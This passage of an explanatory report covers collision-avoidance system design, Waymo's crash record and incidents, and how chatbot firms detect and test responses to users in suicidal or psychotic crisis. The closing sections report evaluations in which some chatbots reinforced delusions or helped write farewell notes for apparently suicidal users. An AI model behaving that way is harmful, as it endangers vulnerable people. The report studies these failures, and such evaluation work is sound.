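The last figure is probably too high. Most of the European advisories told the crew to level off, and the method compared the aircraft's vertical speed after 8 seconds with a fixed standard. A pilot climbing at 2,500 feet per minute who gave a perfect standard response would still be climbing at about 1,050 feet per minute by then, and could be counted as doing the opposite. A second method, which allowed for reaction time and the limit on acceleration, classed 55 percent of all responses as correct and 31 percent as weak. It classed about 5 percent of responses to climb and descend advisories as opposite. But by either method, no more than a third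 of pilots followed climb and descend advisories correctly.

Such responses are rare per hour flown mainly because advisories are rare. *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA* (Drozdowski and Michalski, 2020) found one advisory per 6,567 flight hours in Europe, so a pilot who flies 600 hours a year would get one about every 11 years. Around Boston, the rate was one per 116 hours, partly because American controllers often let pilots keep their distance from other aircraft by sight.

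In a survey of 3,800 pilots by EUROCONTROL and the airline association IATA, crews did not follow 15 percent of advisories, mainly because they could see the other aircraft. A pilot who ignores an unnecessary advisory might well obey in a real emergency, so the measured rates may overstate the danger. But seeing the other aircraft cannot explain all the non-compliance, because pilots in Europe also responded poorly at high altitude, where they are less likely to see it in time.

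Reversing an advisory helps only if a pilot follows the new one. Michalski and Drozdowski found that pilots failed to respond correctly to more than half of the strengthened or reversed advisories, although the sample included only about 30 such advisories. In earlier EUROCONTROL figures reported by Fortune (2015), pilots responded wrongly to about 25 percent of first warnings and 36 percent of follow-up warnings.

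### Designing a system around real pilots

The change proposed after Überlingen dealt with one pattern of disobedience. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, argue that TCAS needed a new design to cope with the full range of pilots' responses. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, where they worked, developed the successor, ACAS X, for the US Federal Aviation Administration. TCAS relies on hand-written rules, whereas ACAS X looks up its advice in a table computed in advance.

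The designers first needed realistic encounters between aircraft. Near collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, are too rare to study from radar records alone. Lincoln Laboratory therefore built an airspace encounter model, which uses statistics from recorded traffic to generate realistic artificial encounters. One version used nine months of radar data. It randomly draws a starting situation, using the probability of each feature given the others in the records, and then varies both aircraft's turn rate, vertical rate and airspeed from second to second.

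They also needed a model of the pilot. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer describe an early version in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*. In this model, the pilot has a one-in-six chance of responding each second after a first advisory. The average delay is still 5 seconds, but 16 percent of pilots take at least 10 seconds and 2.6 percent take at least 20, so in some encounters the pilot does not respond in time. Unlike TCAS at Überlingen, the software compares the aircraft's vertical speed during the flight with what each possible response would produce, and uses Bayes' rule to update the probability that the pilot is complying.

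The designers then assign penalties, which in the early version are 1 for a near collision, 0.01 for a first advisory, and about another 0.01 for strengthening or reversing it. An advisory is therefore worth issuing only if it lowers the chance of a near collision by more than about one percentage point.

A method called dynamic programming finds the advice with the lowest expected cost. It starts at the moment when the aircraft would meet, where the costs are known, and works backwards one second at a time. For every combination of altitude difference, vertical speeds and pilot response, it calculates:

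expected cost of an advisory = cost of issuing it + average over possible next situations of the lowest expected cost from there

The calculation considers possible next situations, including ones in which the pilot does nothing. Kochenderfer and colleagues report that the whole calculation took about 10 minutes on a desktop computer and produced a table of about 300 megabytes. Regulators can certify the table, and airlines can update the system by loading a new table without changing any code.

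### When to alert a slow pilot

A simplified example shows how the pilot model affects timing. Two aircraft are flying level at the same altitude and are on course to collide in 20 seconds, but the chance that they will still be on a collision course 5 seconds from now is only 20 percent. The system can tell one pilot to climb immediately, or wait 5 seconds and do so only if the danger remains. Once the pilot starts to respond, the aircraft needs about 5.5 seconds to gain 100 feet.

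If the pilot always responds after exactly 5 seconds, both plans prevent a near collision. The penalty is 0.01 for alerting now and 0.2 × 0.01, or 0.002, for waiting, so the system should wait.

With the variable pilot, an immediate alert leaves 14.5 seconds to start responding, and 6.5 percent of pilots will be too slow. Waiting reduces the time to 9.5 seconds and raises the share of pilots who will be too slow to 16.2 percent.

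alert now: 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.065 = 0.023

wait: 0.2 × (0.01 + 0.162) = 0.034

The system should now alert at once, even though four times in five the alert will prove unnecessary.

Nineteen seconds into an encounter simulated by Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, their software calculated an expected cost of 0.044 for telling the pilot to descend, 0.046 for issuing no advisory and 0.055 for telling the pilot to climb. It advised the pilot to descend, and the aircraft passed 441 feet apart vertically. With TCAS, the same advisory came six seconds later, and a near collision followed. The two systems differ in more than their pilot models, so the pilot model may not account for the whole six-second difference.

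### Collision risk and unnecessary alerts

To isolate the effect of the pilot model, Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer calculated a table that assumed a punctual pilot, in addition to the one for variable pilots. They tested both tables and TCAS on half a million simulated encounters.

| System | Near collisions per million encounters, punctual pilots | Near collisions per million encounters, variable pilots | Encounters with an alert |
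|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS | 113 | 269 | 47.5% |
| Table designed for punctual pilots | 58 | 140 | 11.5% |
| Table designed for variable pilots | 59 | 72 | 12.9% |

Designing the system to allow for variation in pilots' responses roughly halved the risk when pilots did not respond on time, and made almost no difference when they did. The system also issued about 14 more alerts per 1,000 encounters. The test favoured this design because the simulated pilots varied exactly as the designers had assumed. The advantage was smaller with pilots who tended to keep following an earlier instruction after it changed, with 65 near collisions compared with 93 for the system that did not allow for variation.

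Neither pilot model includes a pilot who deliberately does the opposite of a first advisory, as the Tupolev crew did. A simulated pilot who ignores the advisory keeps flying, with small random changes in vertical speed. If a pilot descended after being told to climb, the software would plan from the actual descent rather than an assumed climb, but these tests do not measure how well it would perform.

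Kochenderfer and colleagues tested a later, more carefully tuned version of ACAS X. TCAS cut the risk of a near collision to 9.0 percent of the risk with no system, and ACAS X cut it to 4.8 percent. ACAS X gave 40 percent fewer alerts overall. It did worse on approaches to parallel runways, where it issued 38 percent more advisories than TCAS because the designers had not explicitly modelled such approaches. Lee and colleagues' adaptive stress testing gave engineers another way to look for weaknesses.

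ACAS X has since grown into a family of systems, with versions for airliners, large and small drones, and helicopters, according to *ACAS X* by MGHPCC, a research computing centre in Massachusetts. The airliner version must work alongside TCAS, which European rules still required when Michalski and Drozdowski did their study. Some manufacturers also make their aircraft less reliant on pilots' reactions. Because crews sometimes respond too weakly or too strongly, Airbus offers a function on several of its airliners that lets the autopilot fly the advisory.

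### Why city traffic is harder

An aircraft encounter usually involves only two aircraft, which keeps the table small enough to calculate. None of the 1,084 encounters with an advisory in Michalski and Drozdowski's data involved a third aircraft. If a car's software had to distinguish 1,000 combinations of position and speed for each pedestrian, its table would need 1,000 entries for one pedestrian and a trillion for four.

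Pilots also hold licences and train for these advisories, while a driver may meet a three-year-old or someone who is drunk. The system gives pilots an instruction from a short list, so disobedience is easy to define, whereas a pedestrian at the kerb receives no instruction. The aircraft's transponder reports each advisory to radar stations on the ground, so researchers can count both the advisories and the responses. Lincoln Laboratory began monitoring aircraft around Boston in the mid-1970s, before TCAS existed. By contrast, in most places nobody records the thousands of pedestrians who stay on the kerb.

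## What robotaxis have met on the road

Robotaxis drive among people who have not been trained to respond to them. Waymo publishes the fullest results. According to its Safety Impact page, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares the number of crashes its cars were in, whoever caused them, with the number expected from average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

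| Crashes in which | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Waymo's crashes | Expected from human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone was seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 |
| Someone reported any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 | 1,024 |
| An airbag went off in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 437 |

A count of three could easily have been higher or lower by chance, but not by enough to explain a gap this large. The 95 percent range for the reduction in serious crashes is about 85 to 99 percent. The count may be slightly low, because Waymo relies on police reports to confirm serious injuries and marks a crash as "unknown" if it doesn't have the report by the time it publishes.

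### How Waymo builds the benchmark

Waymo calculates human crash rates from police crash records and estimates of the miles people drive in the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways, where its own cars have few miles so far. It counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes, because the average crash involves 1.8 vehicles and counting crashes would make human drivers look nearly twice as safe as they are. It gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, since crash rates are generally higher in the denser parts of a city. It corrects for unreported crashes in the any-injury figure but not in the figures for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes human drivers look somewhat safer on those measures than they are.

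Crash rates are higher late at night, but the benchmark cannot adjust for time of day because nobody publishes human mileage by the hour. It also describes the average driver, including those who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Streetsblog USA (2026) called this bar "way too low" in a headline. Waymo would also like to compare its cars with sober drivers, but nobody knows how many miles people drive sober.

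The best independent check is *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash narratives that companies had filed with NHTSA from 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68 percent below that of human drivers. The rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix, 35 percent lower in San Francisco and 3 percent higher in Austin, where there was little data.

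The two studies disagree most about how often human drivers crash. For San Francisco, the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues gives 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo's benchmark is 6.71. Correcting for unreported crashes raises the lower figure only to about 1.9. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from geography, because IIHS averaged over the whole urban area and Waymo weighted its figure towards the streets its cars use. Waymo's approach is fairer in principle, but it makes the benchmark depend heavily on the weighting. The overall conclusion doesn't depend on it, because Waymo's rate of 0.67 across all its cities is still 55 percent below the IIHS human average of 1.49, even without correcting for unreported crashes.

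Empty cars also complicate comparisons of injury rates. Of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved a car with nobody inside, so there were fewer people who could be hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, measured this effect using crashes from all the US companies that report to NHTSA. Someone was injured in 28 percent of the driverless crashes, compared with 66 percent of crashes with human drivers. Among occupied robotaxis, the figure was 44 percent, which closes about 42 percent of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and its airbag crashes are also down by 82 percent.

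### Who hits whom

The breakdown by crash type gives a better idea of how the cars deal with other people's behaviour. These figures cover crashes with any reported injury.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
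| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| Secondary, following an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |

If every two-car crash were one driver's fault, a car that never made a mistake but did nothing to compensate for other people's would have half as many crashes as the average car. Waymo's 96 percent reduction at intersections is much larger. About 202 of the 404 expected crashes would have been the other driver's fault, and Waymo had only 15 in total, so its cars seem to avoid at least nine in ten of the crashes that other drivers would have caused. Airbag crashes at intersections fell by 95 percent, so empty seats do not explain the result. Routes that avoid difficult turns may explain part of it. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed paper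 by Waymo's researchers, had already found the same 96 percent reduction over the first 56.7 million miles.

The 48 percent reduction in front-to-rear crashes is about what a car would achieve if it never ran into the vehicle ahead but was still hit from behind as often as a human-driven car. In the two-vehicle rear-end crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied, a Waymo ran into another vehicle twice, and another vehicle ran into a Waymo 13 times. Jang found a similar ratio across all companies, with robotaxis hitting another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit. If the ratio from Teoh and colleagues holds for Waymo's 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, another driver ran into the robotaxi in about 76 of them. The benchmark implies about 85 such crashes for human-driven cars, so people seem to run into the back of robotaxis nearly as often as they run into each other. Teoh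 and colleagues estimated that it happens 40 percent less often, but their uncertainty range includes no difference.

Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) examined reports of 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 in which someone was hurt or an airbag went off. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. In 24 of those 48, the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light, where a car can do very little to avoid being hit by an inattentive driver.

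Some robotaxis may provoke these crashes by braking when a human would not. Understanding AI found a couple of cases where a Waymo may have braked for something that wasn't there. Jang found that robotaxis were standing still in 52 percent of rear-end crashes, compared with 65 percent for human-driven cars. That rules out a tendency to stand still in odd places as the main cause, but it doesn't settle whether abrupt braking is to blame, because those crashes would be counted among the ones where the car was moving.

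Waymo's cars also do less well when other drivers come at them out of control. Secondary crashes, in which an earlier collision sends a vehicle into the robotaxi, are down by only 59 percent. In head-on crashes, airbags went off 9 times, compared with an expected 13, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

### Four kinds of dangerous encounter

Companies write the crash narratives themselves, and the wording can mislead. Jang used a language model to judge from the narratives which vehicle had hit the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the robotaxi had hit the other vehicle, but the model reached that conclusion in only 7. The narratives also describe what the car did but seldom what it had predicted.

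On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her in front of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her, then pulled over with her underneath it, dragging her about 20 feet. An engineering review that Cruise commissioned found that the software had misclassified the impact as a side collision, after which clearing the lane would have been reasonable. Cruise stopped its driverless operations, then recalled 950 cars to change how they behaved after a crash. General Motors later closed the robotaxi business.

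Staying put after a crash can also be wrong. In November 2025, a teenager in Scottsdale, Arizona, opened the door of a moving Waymo and got out. The car braked hard but ran over his foot at 4 mph and stayed on it for more than eight minutes, until emergency crews lifted the car off. Understanding AI suggests that Waymo may have made its software more cautious about moving after a crash because of what happened to Cruise. To handle both cases, the software would need to detect where the person is, but a person under the car is largely out of view of sensors designed to monitor the road.

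**A child near a school.** In January 2026, a nine-year-old ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California, during morning drop-off. A Waymo robotaxi travelling at 17 mph braked to about 6 mph before hitting the child, who had minor injuries. The speed limit was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone began 40 feet away. The NTSB opened an investigation.

The Waymo reacted quickly but was approaching too fast to stop for a child it could not yet see. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so slowing from the reported 17 mph to 6 mph takes a distance proportional to 17² − 6², or 253. Stopping from 15 mph takes a distance proportional to 15², or 225. If the child had appeared at the same distance and the car had braked equally hard, it would have stopped in time from 15 mph.

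**Drivers on the wrong side of the road.** The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces Waymo's account of a collision in Los Angeles in September 2026. A speeding SUV entered an intersection, crossed three lanes and drove towards the Waymo against traffic. The Waymo had begun to slow when the SUV hit it head-on and pushed it back into a streetlight. The SUV's driver went to hospital with what Waymo described as alleged serious injuries.

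Two months earlier, also in Los Angeles, a car hit a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard, crossed the double yellow line and hit a Waymo. The pedestrian was seriously injured, and two passengers in the Waymo reported injuries, according to The Machine Record. Waymo's data classifies a crash by the worst injury to anyone in the sequence of events, so a crash like this can count as serious even though the robotaxi never touched the pedestrian. Neither account mentions a change to the software, and it is hard to see what change would have helped, other than predicting the other driver's path several seconds earlier.

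**Stopped school buses.** American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights because children may run across the road. The rule guards against this rare behaviour without anyone having to predict which child will run. In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating Waymo after a video from Atlanta showed one of its cars driving round a stopped bus. Waymo changed its software, told NHTSA that every affected car had the fix by 17 November, and filed a recall in December. The recall filing reported no collisions, according to The Machine Record.

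On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). NHTSA says most of the incidents it had identified happened after the fix (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, 2026). The total number of incidents is not public. Waymo's fleet drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, so the rate of incidents per mile may still have fallen. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

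Waymo's illegal passes of stopped school buses don't show up in its crash rate, because no child was in the way. If a child runs out in front of a passing car at one in 10,000 stopped buses, a car could pass hundreds illegally before hitting anyone.

### The reference driver

Waymo also compares its cars with a reference driver called NIEON ("non-impaired with eyes on the conflict"), because a crash rate doesn't show whether a good driver would have avoided a particular collision. NIEON represents someone who is sober and already looking at the danger, which human drivers often are not.

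NIEON's reactions come from Waymo's response-time model, in which drivers respond faster to events that unfold quickly. Analysts mark the moment when the first sign of trouble appears, and the moment when an attentive driver could no longer believe that things would proceed normally. The interval between the two sets the response time:

response time = a constant + a multiple of the interval

A fixed reaction time would apply equally to a car that suddenly swings across the lane and one that drifts slowly over the line, even though the first sign of a drift is much more ambiguous.

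Waymo has tested its software on reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. In a 2022 study where it replaced only the driver who had not started the crash, Waymo also tested a model of an attentive human driver. The model avoided 62.5 percent of the crashes and the software avoided 75 percent. So an attentive human would have prevented most of these fatal crashes, and the software's advantage was much smaller over such a driver than over the average one. Waymo built the driver model, the software and the simulation, which is a reason for someone else to repeat the test.

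Waymo also used a model of an attentive driver to defend its car's performance in Santa Monica, saying that such a driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph instead of 6. The 14 mph figure is plausible. If both brake at 7 m/s², a driver who starts braking 0.3 seconds later than the car hits the child at 14 mph, and one who starts half a second later hits at the full 17 mph. But Waymo compared the two at the same initial speed of 17 mph. A careful parent who knew the school might have been driving at 10 mph, and could then have stopped in time even if they started braking 0.3 seconds later than the car.

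Lawmakers have adopted similar standards, some more precise than others. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways, compares the system with a "competent and careful" human driver. In its guidance for a vehicle cutting in, that driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk, another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and 0.6 seconds more to reach full braking of 0.774 g. Engineers can use these figures to calculate which cut-ins a system must handle without crashing. The figures are much less useful on a city street, where the danger may be a child who is not yet visible.

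Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 instead requires the government to set safety principles aimed at making self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. This standard excludes drunk and distracted drivers, so it is higher than Waymo's benchmark. It can also cover speed and anticipation as well as reaction time. But nobody has measured how often careful and competent drivers crash, so a regulator would have to combine crash data with reconstructions and its own judgement of what a careful driver would do.

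### Harm that crash rates miss

On a rainy morning in October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge, though it was not approved for freeways. It stopped in the right-hand lane just past an entrance ramp. Four vehicles went round it safely, but a fifth collided with a pickup truck in the next lane while trying to do so. The truck broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Waymo's comparison omits this crash both because it happened on a freeway and because no vehicle hit the Waymo. The second exclusion is consistent with police data, which would not count an untouched car as a crashed vehicle either. However, an automated car may stop in dangerous places more often than a human would.

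Robotaxis can also cause harm without a crash. In March 2026, a driverless Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. The Verge Today (2026) points out that such incidents rarely appear in the data that companies must report. No agency counts how often human drivers hold up ambulances, so there is no human benchmark either. Cities could keep that count from their dispatch records, making it possible to weigh the delays against the injuries that robotaxis prevent.

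A software failure can also affect a whole fleet at once. In April 2026, robotaxis run by the Chinese company Apollo Go stopped all over Wuhan, including on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed. Human drivers make mistakes separately, so a city's crash rate changes little from day to day, but a fleet could have an excellent record for years and then many crashes in one afternoon. Standard confidence intervals assume that crashes are independent, so they do not account for this risk.

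Critics differ over how much these gaps matter. In *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, Zipper (2026) argues that the question is unsettled and that there are better ways to prevent road deaths anyway. The first claim was already hard to defend for injury crashes in January, and the independent IIHS study has since made it harder. It is more reasonable for deaths. Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, a rate that would mean about six over the distance Waymo has driven. Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it considers its mileage too low for a reliable one. At least one person has died in a crash with a Waymo, a motorcyclist who ran into the back of one in September 2025 and was thrown in front of another car.

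By the rule of three, a kind of failure that has never happened in Waymo's 271.3 million miles could still occur as often as 1.1 times per 100 million miles, which is roughly the US rate of road deaths from all causes combined. Waymo's record is therefore strong evidence about events its cars meet all the time, such as red-light runners, careless turns and pedestrians who step out. Evidence about rarer events has to come from simulation and from close study of incidents like the school-bus violations, in which nobody was hurt.

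The results also apply only to Waymo's cars and the places where they have driven. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the cars stay on urban roads Waymo has mapped in advance. None of Waymo's five areas gets much snow, and the company's comparison does not yet cover freeways, where crashes happen at higher speeds. Other US companies do not publish enough mileage data to calculate their crash rates. IIHS president David Harkey, quoted in IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), said that federal data collection "isn't good enough" to monitor a large expansion continuously. Requiring every company to report its driverless miles would be an easy first step.

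## Recognising chatbot users in crisis

A chatbot company knows how many people use its product each week, but it can only infer from their messages which of them are in danger. The main public estimates come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). The last column of the table applies the user rates to 800 million weekly users, a figure that HT World's *ChatGPT discloses data on users exhibiting suicidal ideation or psychosis symptoms* attributes to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

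| Sign in a given week | Share of users | Share of messages | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

One person can show several of these signs, so adding the rows together could count some people more than once. By September 2026 ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). If the rates have stayed the same, about 1.5 million people a week now show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 700,000 show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

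The rates per user are higher because a user is counted after a single message that shows a sign, while the rate per message is a share of all messages sent. Suppose 10,000 people send 20 messages each in a week, and seven of them show signs of psychosis in three messages each. That is 0.07 percent of users but only 21 of 200,000 messages, or about 0.01 percent. The two suicide figures also use different definitions. The user rate covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message rate includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

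OpenAI warns that such conversations are hard to detect, that small differences in method can significantly alter the figures, and that its estimates may change materially as its definitions and methods develop and its user population changes. The figures also cover only what people reveal, so they miss someone who is planning suicide but asks ChatGPT just for help with a spreadsheet.

Newer figures are scarce. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) raises the number of weekly users to 900 million but does not update the rates. Anthropic described its safeguards for users in crisis in December 2025 but did not estimate how many there are. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* reports that Anthropic analysed a million conversations with its chatbot, Claude, from March and April 2026 and found that roughly 6 percent involved personal guidance.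 Most people who want guidance are not in crisis, so this figure is of little use for estimating the rate of emergencies.

The measured share of chatbot conversations about mental health depends heavily on the definition used. McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, used a language model to classify 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations. When they counted only conversations in which a real person explicitly sought help for a psychological problem, 0.21 percent qualified. When they counted any conversation that touched on mental health, 4.90 percent did, 23 times as many.

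### How accurate a detector has to be

Suppose a detector correctly flags 95 percent of users with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. At OpenAI's base rate of 0.15 percent, 1,500 of every million users show such signs. The detector finds 1,425 of them and misses 75. It also wrongly flags 9,985 of the other 998,500 users.

precision = 1,425 ÷ (1,425 + 9,985) = about 12%

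Seven of every eight people it flags are therefore false alarms. Reducing false alarms would raise precision far more than perfect recall, which would raise it only to 13 percent.

| Other users wrongly flagged | False alarms per million users | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,985 | 12% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 59% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 93% |

OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false alarms to get useful recall.

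Companies also screen the same people every week. If the false alarms in the first row were spread randomly across people, 41 percent of ordinary users would trigger at least one in a year. In practice, the same people, such as novelists and nurses, would probably trigger them repeatedly.

The same arithmetic explains why estimates of prevalence are so fragile. The detector above flags 1.14 percent of users, nearly eight times the true share. An analyst who knows its error rates can correct for this:

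true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false-alarm rate)

But if the analyst believes the false-alarm rate is 1 percent when it is really 0.9 percent, the corrected estimate is 0.04 percent instead of 0.15 percent. OpenAI's post doesn't give its detector's recall or false-alarm rate.

McBain and colleagues published their classifier's error rates. In a sample of 370 conversations, it had a recall of 87 percent, wrongly flagged 5 percent of the conversations unrelated to mental health and had a precision of 67 percent. These figures are consistent only if about one in ten of the sampled conversations concerned mental health. At a base rate of 0.15 percent, the same error rates would give a precision below 3 percent. They also cast doubt on the broader of the study's two estimates. Wrongly flagging 5 percent of the whole dataset would produce about 30,000 false alarms,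 roughly as many conversations as the classifier flagged in total. Either it wrongly flagged a smaller share of the full dataset, or few of the conversations it flagged were about mental health.

### The record in medicine

For about 50 years, doctors have tried to identify patients at high risk of suicide, first with questionnaires and more recently with machine learning. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combined 53 studies of models that predict suicide or self-harm treated in hospital. The models found 45 to 82 percent of cases and wrongly flagged 5 to 9 percent of other people. At the base rates typical of the studies, 6 to 17 percent of the people flagged were actual cases.

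Some individual studies report much higher precision, often because the researchers selected equal numbers of people who did and did not harm themselves. That sets the base rate at 50 percent. To show what a model would achieve elsewhere, Spittal and colleagues used the likelihood ratio, which is recall divided by the false-alarm rate:

odds after a flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio

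They assumed a ratio of 10, slightly better than the models they reviewed.

| Outcome within a year | Base rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide in the general population | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 17% |
| Further self-harm after hospital treatment for it | 16% | 66% |

The chatbot detector in the earlier example has a ratio of 95. This is more plausible than it sounds, because the detector only has to recognise what someone has written, whereas the medical models predict what someone will do months later. But the share of ChatGPT users who show explicit signs in a week is 15 times the share of the general population who die by suicide in a year. So even a perfect detector of these signs would mostly flag people who will not die by suicide, though many of them may still need help.

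More advanced models have the same limit. *Predicting suicide death among veterans after psychiatric hospitalization using transformer based models* tested the type of neural network that chatbots use. The 5 percent of patients the network rated most at risk included 45 percent of those who died by suicide within 180 days of leaving hospital, but only 1.6 percent of this group died by suicide in that period.

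Spittal and colleagues conclude that such models are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment. *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* replies that low precision can be acceptable if the response is cheap. It cites a cost analysis of US primary care, which found that a safety plan and telephone call were worth providing if at least 0.07 percent of the people flagged would otherwise die by suicide. The threshold for a course of cognitive behavioural therapy was 0.2 percent. By these thresholds, the 0.1 percent precision in the table's first row would justify the safety plan and call but not the therapy.

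The reply is persuasive for chatbots, where the mildest response is almost no burden. Anthropic runs a small AI model that scans conversations on Claude.ai and shows a banner with helplines when it detects a possible risk. Anthropic designed the model to flag fictional scenarios about suicide too, so some novelists will see the banner. A company that contacts another person about a user needs much higher precision.

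### Testing on selected cases

A developer also needs to know how the chatbot replies to someone in crisis. Ordinary test sets are little help because they contain few such messages. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026) found suicidal thoughts in only 73 of the health-AI test queries it examined, or 0.39 percent. Only nine of those came from the newer sets built around conversations.

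Developers therefore collect hard cases on purpose. For each of its three areas, OpenAI assembled more than 1,000 conversations likely to draw a bad response. Automated graders checked whether the replies met OpenAI's written definitions of good behaviour. The table compares the new version of GPT-5 with the previous one. The fall in failures on the test is calculated from the scores.

| Conversations about | Previous version complied | New version complied | Fall in failures on the test | OpenAI's estimate of the fall in real use |
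|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 27% | 92% | 89% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 94% | about 80% |

The previous version's 73 percent failure rate on the test is not its failure rate in real conversations about psychosis and mania, and the new version's 8 percent may not be either. Suppose the test represents the hardest twentieth of such conversations, and the new model fails in 8 percent of those and 0.5 percent of the rest. Its overall failure rate would then be about 0.9 percent. Doing this calculation for ChatGPT requires knowing how common the hard cases are. Selection can also exaggerate progress. If developers pick conversations because an old model failed on them, that model will score badly even if it usually does well.

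OpenAI also asked psychiatrists and psychologists to compare more than 1,800 replies. They found 39 to 52 percent fewer undesirable answers from the new model than from the older GPT-4o. The experts agreed with one another on whether an answer was desirable only 71 to 77 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from coin tosses. A score of 92 percent therefore measures compliance with OpenAI's definitions, and other experts might judge the same answers differently.

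Long conversations need separate tests because single-message tests can miss failures that appear over several messages. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its safeguards needed strengthening in long conversations, and later reported over 95 percent reliability on a new set of difficult ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6 percent of single messages that showed clear risk, but in only 86 percent of scenarios that ran over several messages. The older Opus 4.1 scored 97.2 and 56 percent, so the single-message test barely distinguished the two models.

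Anthropic also had newer models continue real conversations from the middle. Users had shared these conversations through its feedback button, and older models had handled some of them badly. Responding well is harder in this test because a model treats the earlier replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 91 percent of these cases and Opus 4.1 in 36 percent.

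### Simulated users

A simulated user, played by another language model, can react to the chatbot being tested, whereas the user's messages in a recorded conversation are already fixed. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) developed VERA-MH, an open test that simulates conversations, has an AI judge assess them and then rates the chatbot. Each simulated user has a set level of suicide risk, from none to immediate, and a set willingness to disclose it. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), three clinicians checked the judge by rating each of 90 conversations without knowing which chatbot had taken part.

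The largest independent test so far comes from Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour. In August 2026 it published more than 50,000 conversations between 157 simulated users and 77 versions of models from eight developers. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised patterns from real chats, which Transluce used to make its simulated users more realistic.

In simulated conversations, newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide. They reinforced delusions or mania in about 2 to 36 percent of the conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69 to 82 percent for GPT-4o and other older models. The newer models did worse when signs of danger appeared in a request for help with a practical task. Many still helped with a farewell note or a story about suicide when details suggested that the user was writing about themselves. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that helpful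 and harmful behaviour increasingly occurred in the same reply, for example when a model recommended support and also wrote the note. Such a reply would pass a test that checked only for a helpline number.

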